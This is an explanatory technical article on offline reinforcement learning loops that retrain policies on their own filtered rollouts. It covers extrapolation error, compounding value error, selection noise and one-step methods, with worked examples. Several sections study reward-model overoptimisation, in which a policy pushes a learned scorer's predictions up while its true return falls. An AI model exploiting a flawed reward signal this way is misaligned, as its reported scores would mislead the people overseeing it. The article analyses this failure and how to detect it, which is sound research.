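# Adding a Policy's Own Rollouts to Offline Training Data: Gains and Compounding Errors

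## How the loop works

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded attempts at a task and makes no new attempts while it learns. Some methods relax this restriction by letting the trained program make further attempts, adding the ones that score well to the records, and training again, often several times. Researchers hope to end up with more good examples than the original records contain. But a flawed attempt can also score well and enter the data, and the next version of the program then copies it. Researchers have run such loops on simulated robots, real robots and language models, and have disagreed about how many rounds are worthwhile.

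### A robot and its records

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, is a standard test case. At every time step the robot is in a *state*, the positions and speeds of its body and joints. It takes an *action*, a torque at each joint, and receives a *reward*, a number that rises with forward speed and falls with effort. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and a *rollout* is a trajectory from running a policy. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often discounted so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

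Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$ of length $H$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $d_0$ gives the chances of each starting state and $T$ the chances of each next state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return under this distribution. The learner controls $\pi$, while $T$ belongs to the world. So a rollout that uses the true $T$ is evidence about what the policy does, and a rollout that uses an estimate of $T$ is a prediction. Much of the disagreement about self-generated data comes down to this difference.

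Ordinary, or "online", reinforcement learning repeatedly runs the latest policy in the environment and updates it on the results. Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, explains why this often isn't feasible. Trials can be expensive, as in laboratory experiments for drug design, or dangerous, as with robots working around people, and accurate simulators are hard to build. In medicine, the clearest case, nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of what doctors did and what followed. In the offline setting, the learner gets only records like these. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them is called the *behaviour policy*.

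### The D4RL benchmark and its score

Most experiments on simulated robots in this area use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released with simulators for testing the finished policies. For HalfCheetah, they made the "medium" dataset by training a policy online, stopping early, and recording a million steps from it. "Random" holds a million steps from an untrained network. "Medium-replay" holds all the steps collected while training the policy to the medium level, 101,000 in the original release, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts. Other D4RL tasks involve mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. The mazes test *stitching*, which is whether a method can combine a recorded path from A to B with another from B to C to get from A to C.

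The D4RL score puts returns on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

A policy that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and a task-specific expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the random and expert returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy with a return of 5,000 scores 42.5. A policy can score above 100 because the expert is itself a trained network and can be outperformed.

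Scores on D4RL, "still the default offline RL benchmark" according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), need careful interpretation. D4RL runs on software that nobody maintains, and the Minari library has regenerated many of its tasks. Minari also has new walking-robot datasets with a HalfCheetah expert 1.34 times as strong as the old one, so a score of 100 there means a much higher return than 100 on D4RL. The older tasks have also become easy, so a gain of two or three points on one of them is now weak evidence for any method. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024 and instead uses *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a harder suite of 85 datasets.

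### What a fixed dataset lacks

If no recorded attempt shows a fast gallop, an offline learner may have no way to discover one. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside because no offline algorithm can address it, and focus on a subtler one. To beat the recorded behaviour, a policy has to do something the records do not show. The learner must then predict what would happen for states and actions that the data cover thinly or not at all. Researchers call these *out-of-distribution*, and neural networks are not guaranteed to be accurate on them.

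Offline datasets usually have thin coverage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the largest D4RL dataset has about 4,000 trajectories, while a common text corpus has about 3.8 million sentences. In a 2024 study, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, offline learners often did better with datasets that covered a wide range of states than with narrower datasets of near-optimal behaviour. This seems to support adding real rollouts, even mediocre ones, in states the policy is likely to visit. It supports adding generated rollouts only by extension, because the extra coverage in that study came from the environment.

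Good trajectories are also scarce. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) argue that realistic datasets consist mostly of poor attempts with a few good ones, because good ones are harder to obtain. Most offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, which guards against wild guesses but also keeps performance near the dataset's average. Suppose a novice always earns 0, an expert always earns 1, and one trajectory in three is the expert's. The average return is 0.33, and an algorithm that stays near it leaves most of the expert's skill unused. Hong and colleagues drew high-return trajectories more often during training. Across 62 D4RL datasets, this clearly improved several standard algorithms on mixed data with sparse rewards, and the algorithms performed at least as well as before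 on more uniform data.

Reweighting gets more out of the old trajectories without adding any, but there is a theoretical reason to add new ones from the learner's own policy. Levine and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and co-workers about a policy that learns from the *correct* action in every recorded state and still errs at a rate $\epsilon$. One error can carry the policy into unfamiliar states where it keeps erring, so the bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can visit the states its own policy reaches, and someone supplies the correct action there too, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this lowers the bound from the order of 1,000 mistakes to the order of 1.

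The catch is the someone. In a self-training loop nobody supplies correct actions for the new states. A score takes their place.

### The loop as an algorithm

Start with a dataset $D_0$ and a policy $\pi_0$ that has learned from it. Round $k$ then goes as follows.

1. Generate: run $\pi_{k-1}$ to produce a set of rollouts.
2. Score: assign each rollout a return, measured or estimated.
3. Filter: keep the rollouts whose score passes a threshold $c_k$.
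4. Add: put the survivors into the training data, giving $D_k$.
5. Retrain: learn $\pi_k$ from $D_k$, and go back to the first step or stop.

Suppose the HalfCheetah dataset holds 1,000 attempts with an average return of 5,000, and $\pi_0$ does about as well. It produces 500 rollouts, and 50 of them, averaging 6,300, pass a threshold of 6,000. Adding these 50 raises the dataset's average return only to about 5,060, so a learner that copies everything would hardly improve. A larger gain requires a learner that gives more weight to high returns, or *filtered imitation*, which applies the threshold to the old data as well and copies only the attempts that pass.

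D4RL includes a dataset made by roughly one round of the loop, without the scoring and filtering. For the robot hand tasks, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on 25 human demonstrations per task, ran it, and mixed its rollouts half and half with the demonstrations. The algorithms they tested mostly did no better on this larger dataset than on the demonstrations alone. The tasks are hard and the algorithms are early, mostly from 2018 and 2019, but the result is what one would expect, since a policy can learn little from imitating another imitation policy's average rollout.

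Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which can hurt performance. Younis and colleagues compared plain imitation with imitation of the top tenth of trajectories by return. On the human demonstrations of twirling a pen, the score fell from 56.9 to 17.5, which is unsurprising because a tenth of 25 demonstrations is two or three. On their Hopper datasets (a one-legged robot), plain imitation averaged 95.4 and filtered imitation 95.8. Generating many rollouts before filtering can ease the shortage if the scores are right. Even a correct score can mislead when the environment is random. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) warn in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour.

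### Four design choices

Versions of the loop differ in where the rollouts come from, what scores them, whether the old data are kept, and whether each round continues training the previous policy or trains a new one.

Rollouts from the real environment, or from a simulator that matches it, use the true $T$. A *learned dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward, uses an estimate of $T$. A third option is a sequence model that generates states, actions and rewards together, as the Bootstrapped Transformer of Wang and colleagues does. A model other than the policy can also generate the data. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) produces trajectories with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and uses them to train four standard offline algorithms. With language models, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word),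 and the next state is the same text with the token appended. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, and the only uncertainty is in the score.

The *scorer* may be the environment, a checker such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one, or a learned reward, value or dynamics model. Wang and colleagues rank rollouts by the average log-probability that the sequence model assigns to its own output, which measures how typical a trajectory is, not how good it is. When one learned model both generates and scores rollouts, the same errors affect both steps. For example, a dynamics model that overestimates the speed of a lunge will produce rollouts full of lunges and give them high returns, so the filter selects for the error. An independent scorer might catch the error.

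Each round, a loop can keep all the earlier data, keep the original data but replace the generated data, or drop the original data. Suppose there are 1,000 original trajectories and 500 generated ones pass the filter each round. After four rounds, the original data makes up a third of the total if everything is kept, and two thirds if the generated data is replaced each round. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) keep the original data in the mixture to stop the policy from drifting away.

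They also continue training from the previous policy, with a lower learning rate, because large language models quickly overfit the small datasets that a strict filter leaves. Continuing takes less compute than starting over, but the policy can keep a bad behavior it learned from trajectories that have since been removed from the dataset. Starting over avoids this because the new policy depends only on the current data.

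### Strictly offline loops and growing batches

In a *strictly offline* loop, learned models generate and score the rollouts. All their information about the environment comes from $D_0$, and running more rounds adds none. The loop can still be useful because generated trajectories can join recorded fragments or fill gaps between neighbouring attempts, and a network may learn more easily from data that include these connections explicitly. But if the models are wrong about the gallop, the loop cannot correct the error.

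*Growing-batch* reinforcement learning alternates offline training with fresh data collection. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes it as successive rounds in which a fixed policy collects a batch of data and can change only after the batch is complete. Each batch comes from the real environment, so if a model overestimated a rollout's return, the new data show the true return. The drawback is that an imperfect policy has to run for a whole batch.

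Some loops fall between the two. Gulcehre and colleagues call their method growing-batch, but in their experiments a reward model trained on human preferences does the scoring. Human judgement enters from outside through this model, whose mistakes the later rounds do not correct. The growth of errors depends on whether something outside the loop checks each new batch, which can't be inferred from the method's label.

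### Two senses of "bootstrapping"

The literature uses one word for two things that both occur in these loops. *Value bootstrapping* means estimating the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the reward now is 5, the next estimate is 400 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new estimate is 401. The new estimate inherits 99% of any error in the 400. This *extrapolation error* is largest on out-of-distribution actions, where there are no data to correct it. Bootstrapping can also mean training a model on its own output, as in "Bootstrapped Transformer", though *self-training* is a clearer name for that. Either can happen without the other. Filtered imitation on measured returns involves no value bootstrapping, and an ordinary offline algorithm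 bootstraps values without generating any trajectories.

Self-training goes back to the 1960s. *Self-Training* (2022) surveys its supervised form, in which a classifier labels unlabelled examples, keeps the labels it is confident about, and adds them to the labelled data used to train a new classifier. The examples are real and only the labels are guesses. A trajectory from a learned dynamics model also has guessed states, so there are more sources of error. In reinforcement learning, Wang and Dietterich had by 2001 alternated between generating trajectories and fitting a value function to the best paths found so far, in *Stabilizing Value Function*. Sascha Lange, Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller supplied the terms "pure" batch, for learning from a fixed dataset, and "growing" batch in a 2012 chapter on batch reinforcement learning.

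Researchers have reached four conclusions about how far to take the loop. Advocates of one-step methods estimate the value of the recorded behaviour, improve on it once and stop, because further improvement relies on value estimates for actions the data do not contain. Others generate new trajectories but keep them close to recorded ones, where a learned model is most likely to be accurate. A third group lets the policy move further from the recorded data inside a learned dynamics model, with safeguards such as reducing the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. A fourth group iterates for many rounds, but only if the environment or a reliable checker measures the return of the trajectories added to the data.

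## How an error in one round grows in the next

Researchers who stop after one round and those who run many worry about partly different errors. A value estimate can be wrong about actions missing from the records, a filter can keep rollouts whose scores are too high by chance, and a policy that copies a bad rollout can produce more like it in the next round. Separating these errors helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another, and because chance errors in the scores are less harmful than they seem.

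### The maximum in the Bellman backup

To improve on the recorded behaviour, many offline algorithms bootstrap from the best next action rather than the recorded one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This update is called a *Bellman backup*. It takes the maximum over every action the network can evaluate, recorded or not. Suppose five actions are possible in the next state, each with a true value of 400, and the network estimates them at 380, 390, 400, 410 and 420. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 420, so the backup passes on an overestimate of 20 (19.8 after discounting). In practice the errors are also largest for out-of-distribution actions, so the action with the highest estimate is often one nobody tried.

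Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error and gave a small example in which even perfect data lead to a bad policy. There are two states and two actions. Action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ earns 1 and leads to $s_1$. Action $a_0$ in $s_1$ earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. The best policy alternates between these two steps forever, and the dataset contains exactly these two steps. The learner estimates an action's value from similar recorded examples of the same action. Because there is only one example of each, with $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives $a_1$ a value of 50.25 in both states and $a_0$ a value of 49.75. Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but the data contain no trial of $a_1$ in $s_1$. Since $a_1$ has the higher estimate in both states, the policy always picks it and gets stuck in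 $s_1$.

In online training, an error like this tends to correct itself. The policy tries the overestimated action, the return is lower than predicted, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to explore regions where it has little experience. With a fixed dataset, this correction can't happen because the policy can't try the action.

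### What happened on Hopper and HalfCheetah

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates. DDPG normally collects its own data. Here a fresh DDPG learner had to use data from another DDPG policy, in three setups:

- The dataset held all the steps from a training run of a million steps, with heavy random noise on the actions (Gaussian, 0.5) to spread the data widely.
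- Two learners trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions, with milder noise (0.1).
- The dataset held a million steps from a finished expert.

The experiment used five random seeds for each setup. In all three setups, the passive learner did much worse than the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert data, the learner soon chose actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn.

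The side-by-side setup is the most informative because the two learners had the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. The passive learner lacked data from its own choices, which would have exposed its overestimates. A follow-up, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), separates three possible contributors: bootstrapping amplifies small errors, the data rarely show the actions that the active learner considers bad, and the network extrapolates wrongly to those actions. The problem also occurs outside robotics. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and that the best performers also had stable value estimates.

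Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained another standard algorithm, SAC, on expert data from HalfCheetah. The returns were negative, but the value estimates were large and positive. A negative return is a score below 2.3 on the D4RL scale, about what random actions achieve. In *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, Kumar (2019) reports that training failed with both 10,000 and 100,000 samples, although ten times the data should have helped if the problem were ordinary overfitting.

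They also varied the quality of the data, using a million steps each from a random policy, a partly trained one and a near-optimal one. TD3, which has no protection against unseen actions, often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. This suggests that the learner needs coverage more than good examples, because a random policy tries every kind of action and leaves few whose value the network must estimate without data. Fujimoto and colleagues found something similar on two toy tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, where DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps.

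### How the value error accumulates

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down how the error builds up. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error of the value estimate after $k$ backups, and $\delta_k$ the fresh error that backup $k$ adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Each backup discounts the old error slightly and adds new error. If the new error were at most $\delta$ for every action in every state, the total could never exceed $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. That assumption may not hold for out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces the new error on them.

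This is also why the estimates can grow without bound. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces divergence to "self-excitation". When training raises the estimate for a recorded action, the network's estimates for similar, unrecorded actions rise too, and one of those may set the next target. If an increase of 1 at the recorded action causes an increase of 1.2 at the action with the highest estimate, the target rises by $0.99 \times 1.2 \approx 1.19$. The next update then moves the recorded action's estimate toward this higher target, which raises the target again. The paper's remedy is LayerNorm, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal activations, which here limits how far an increase spreads.

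The other remedy is to restrict the actions over which the maximum is taken. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, trains a generative network to propose actions like the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tests. Kumar and colleagues found BCQ too strict when the data are mediocre, because its results were often close to those of plain imitation. Their algorithm, BEAR, allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than negligible probability, and it did better than BCQ on data from partly trained policies.

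They also proved a bound that shows the trade-off. In the limit, the expected error in the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha\right].$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average fresh error under the data, in the worst case over the allowed policies. $C$ measures how far those policies can stray from the data, and $\alpha$ measures the loss from ruling out better policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $9{,}900\,C\bar\delta + 100\,\alpha$. Real errors are unlikely to be that large, but loosening the restriction on policies does raise $C$ and lower $\alpha$.

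These errors can all arise within a single round, before the new policy has produced any rollouts. They carry into later rounds because the retrained policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. If the same value network scores the rollouts, the filter also tends to keep the ones containing those actions.

### Keeping the top tenth by a noisy score

Filtered imitation avoids value bootstrapping, but its filter is also a source of error because it selects rollouts by a noisy score. Suppose a rollout's score is $S = R + N$, where the true return $R$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise $N$ is independent of $R$ and normal with mean 0 and the same variance. We can use this model to calculate the expected true return of the rollouts that pass the filter.

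Write the surplus of the score over the mean as $S - \mu = (R - \mu) + N$. The two terms on the right have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. So, once the sum is known, each must account for half of it on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - \mu).$$

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above its mean, so the survivors' scores average $1.755 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.48\,\sigma$ above $\mu$. Their true returns average only $1.24\,\sigma$ above it, half as much. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, the survivors scored 6,300 on average, against 5,000 for all rollouts. If half the variance in those scores was noise, the survivors' true average was about 5,650.

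*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version, in which the fraction of the apparent gain that is real is $\mathrm{Var}(R)/(\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(N))$, where $R$ is the true reward and $N$ is the noise. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of the apparent gain is real. The paper treats this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

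About half of the apparent gain is real, whatever the threshold. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the apparent gain to $3.77\,\sigma$ and the true gain to $1.88\,\sigma$. A stricter filter therefore selects better rollouts, but it also widens the gap between their scores and their true returns. This noise wastes effort and inflates expectations, but it never lowers the true return.

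That conclusion depends on the noise being equally large for every rollout. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example where it isn't. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain 990 trials of the first action and one trial each of ten others, the chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1 is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will then choose an action whose average there is 1 but whose expected reward is only 1/4, half that of the best action. They prove that, for some problems of this kind, such a failure persists even with far more data and with the best action making up over 90% of it.

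Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks with the number of trials. In this example, their formula gives a penalty of about 2.24 for an action tried once and 0.07 for the sure action. The lucky action's score drops to −1.24 and the sure action's to 0.43, so the learner correctly picks the sure action. Filtering rollouts carries the same risk, because those far from the data usually have the least reliable scores, and a filter without a penalty will let through too many of them. Luck in a random environment can also act like noise in the score.

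### What one round passes to the next

Noise in an individual measurement mostly fades between rounds. If a sensor fault gives a mediocre rollout a high score, the next policy copies some mediocre behaviour, but the fault does not recur. An error tied to behaviour, such as the scorer overrating lunges, grows because each policy lunges more than the last and the same scorer overrates its rollouts again.

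Repeated filtering with a fixed scorer amounts to one very strict filter. If each new policy exactly reproduces the distribution of rollouts that passed, keeping the top tenth five times is the same as keeping the top 1 in 100,000 of the original policy's rollouts. Iterating is attractive because each of the five rounds needs only a modest number of samples, while a single round would need 100,000 rollouts to find one that good. But it also puts 100,000-to-1 selection pressure on a scorer that may have been tested only on ordinary rollouts.

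A simple recursion gives a sense of how fast errors can grow. Let each round add a fresh error $e$ and pass on a fraction $L$ of the old error, so that $E_k = e + L\,E_{k-1}$, starting from $E_0 = 0$. After $K$ rounds,

$$E_K = e\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^K - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1),$$

and $E_K = Ke$ when $L = 1$. With $e = 1$:

| Rounds | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.5$ |
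|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 113 |

If $L$ is below 1, the total error never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, so one can keep running rounds. If $L$ is above 1, almost all the error accumulates in the late rounds. The recursion is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to a real loop, where $L$ would change from round to round. Kumar and colleagues published an inequality of the same form with $L = \gamma$, but each step in theirs is a backup rather than a whole round.

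Checking each new batch against true returns should lower $L$. $L$ should be higher when the same model generates and scores the rollouts, when generated data replace the original data, or when each round changes the policy a lot. Repeatedly updating the policy against a single value estimate can also raise $L$, and this is a large part of the argument for one-step methods. In a learned dynamics model, error can also grow within each rollout as the rollout gets longer.

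Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closest to testing some of this directly. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model on comparisons between outputs, then trains a language model to score well on it. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, trained a new small reward model, and optimised the policy against it.

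The gap between the small model's scores and the judge's tended to shrink over the rounds but never vanished, and the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, roughly as expected with $L$ below 1. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early mistakes. Fresh labels for the reward model therefore do not necessarily undo what a policy has already learned. These results still depend on fresh comparisons, which a strictly offline loop cannot collect.

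### Five rounds with a scorer that is right near the data

The numbers in this next example are also illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Let $x$ be the policy's distance from the original data, and suppose each round increases $x$ by one. Near the data, the return rises with $x$. The scorer has learned this trend, so it predicts a return of $x$. The true return is $x - x^2/4$.

| Round ($x$) | Predicted return | True return | Gap |
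|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.25 | 6.25 |

All five rounds look equally successful by score, but the true return is highest after the second round, falls back to the original policy's level by the fourth, and is below it after the fifth. Measuring the third policy's true return would be enough to catch the decline, as would retraining the scorer on measured returns near $x = 2$. The true slope, $1 - x/2$, is zero at that point, so moving further gains nothing.

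If selection noise meant that only half of the predicted gain was real to begin with, the true return would be $x/2 - x^2/4$, which peaks at 0.25 after one round and falls back to zero after two. Noise that is harmless on its own can therefore halve the number of useful rounds when the scorer is also unreliable away from the data.

The shape of the curve has some experimental support. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then generated $n$ outputs for each prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest. They measured the policy's movement by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the true score followed

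$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which is exactly the curve in the example if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$. They chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Since noise alone cannot make the true score fall, they attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to reward models failing on unfamiliar outputs. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. These were single rounds with language models, so the experiment supports the general shape of the curve but cannot tell anyone where a robot's fifth round would land.

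A reward model needs much more data before a policy can safely move further from its starting point, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, D)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $D$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. This form fitted their experiments well, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward. Their theory assumes that the outputs to compare are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A loop that collects new comparisons on each policy's outputs breaks that assumption and might do better.

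Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such a loop for policies trained by reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, cover the same total distance $d$ as a single round, their formula predicts an extra true score of $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,\beta d$. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the original policy, which requires fresh labels.

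### Telling the errors apart

If value bootstrapping is at fault, the problem should appear before any rollouts enter the data. The value estimates climb above the returns the policy earns when run, and longer training may widen the gap. Narrow expert data should give worse results than random data of the same size. Adding more of the same data should not help, but taking the maximum only over actions the data covers well should help.

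Scoring the surviving rollouts again with independent noise should reveal selection noise. Their average score falls back towards the mean, halfway if the noise and the true returns have equal variance, but the next policy's true return still improves. A stricter threshold should improve it further. If a stricter threshold makes it worse, the scorer is probably less reliable for unusual rollouts or consistently wrong about some behaviour.

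Errors that pass from round to round should appear in the gap between predicted and measured returns. Under the recursion, successive rounds add $e$, $eL$, $eL^2$ and so on to this gap, so the ratio of each increase to the one before is an estimate of $L$. Two rounds are too few for a useful estimate, because the gap after two rounds is 1.5, 2 or 2.5 for the three values of $L$ in the table, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the difference.

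When a policy has moved beyond the range where its scorer is accurate, its scores should rise steadily while its measured return peaks and then falls. In the five-round example, the gap increases by 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, so the estimated $L$ starts at 3 and drops towards 1 while the true return collapses. A falling $L$ therefore doesn't justify another round if it is still above 1. The peak should come later with a better scorer, and earlier if each round takes a larger step.

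## The case for stopping after one round of improvement

Most offline algorithms improve a policy many thousands of times against value estimates that come from the same data. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that improving it once often works better. They used a fixed dataset with no added rollouts, so each "step" of policy improvement in their study corresponds only to the retraining part of a round. The study is still the best-developed argument for stopping early, and some of it carries over to loops that do add rollouts.

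### One template, three algorithms

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe offline algorithms with a template that starts from an imitation of the behaviour policy $\beta$ and repeats two steps $K$ times. The evaluation step estimates the value of the current policy from the dataset. The improvement step then finds a policy that gives more probability to actions with high estimated values but stays near $\beta$.

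- The one-step algorithm sets $K = 1$.
- The multi-step algorithm used $K = 5$ in the experiments, with long training for each evaluation and each improvement.
- The iterative actor-critic, the usual design, alternates tiny updates. In the experiments it made 100,000 updates to the policy, with two updates to the value network after each one.

The one-step algorithm evaluates only $\beta$, the policy that collected the data. It can bootstrap from the next action in the record because $\beta$ chose that action. From the second step on, the other two algorithms must estimate the value of actions that $\beta$ might never have taken.

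The improvement can be simple. One version draws several actions from the imitation of $\beta$ and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for diverging from $\beta$, and a third imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated values.

A known bound guarantees that a small enough step improves on $\beta$, but for $\gamma = 0.99$ the guarantee holds only if the average total variation distance between the new policy and $\beta$ (roughly, the share of decisions on which they differ) is below 1/198, or about half a percent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace the bound's large penalty with an adjustable constant, so the theory justifies the form of their algorithm but not the size of its steps. They know of no similar guarantee for the other two algorithms.

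### Why repeated improvement finds the errors

Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that evaluation makes at one state and action, whether from scarce data or an imperfect network. The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q^\pi(s',a')\right] + \varepsilon(s,a).$$

The true value $Q^\pi$ satisfies the same equation without $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the two equations shows that the gap between estimate and truth is $\varepsilon(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap at the next step. Substituting this repeatedly gives

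$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

So errors add up along the policy's path just as rewards do. An algorithm that keeps improving the policy against these estimates searches for a high total of $r + \varepsilon$, and it cannot use the dataset to separate the reward $r$ from the error $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 in some thinly recorded region and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a policy that spends a fraction $f$ of its discounted time in that region is then overestimated by $100f$. This overestimate is 1 for a behaviour policy $\beta$ that spends 1% of its time there, and 50 for a later policy that spends half its time there. The first round of improvement uses the value of $\beta$, which contains little of this error, while the second uses the value of a policy that may already visit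 the region more often.

The derivation assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the same for every policy. This simplification is reasonable because the data don't change between steps and each value network usually starts from the previous one's weights. The argument still holds if the errors are only strongly correlated from step to step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the resulting problem *iterative error exploitation*. They distinguish it from distribution shift, which makes any policy far from $\beta$ hard to evaluate because few records are relevant to it, even if the policy wasn't optimised against the estimate.

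### A gridworld with noisy walls

Their 15-by-15 gridworld isolates error exploitation by telling the learner how every move works, so that it has to estimate only the rewards. Actions in the top right square always earn 1. The 29 squares along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The data consist of 100 trajectories of 100 steps, collected by a behaviour policy that mixes optimal moves (20%) with random ones (80%). The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

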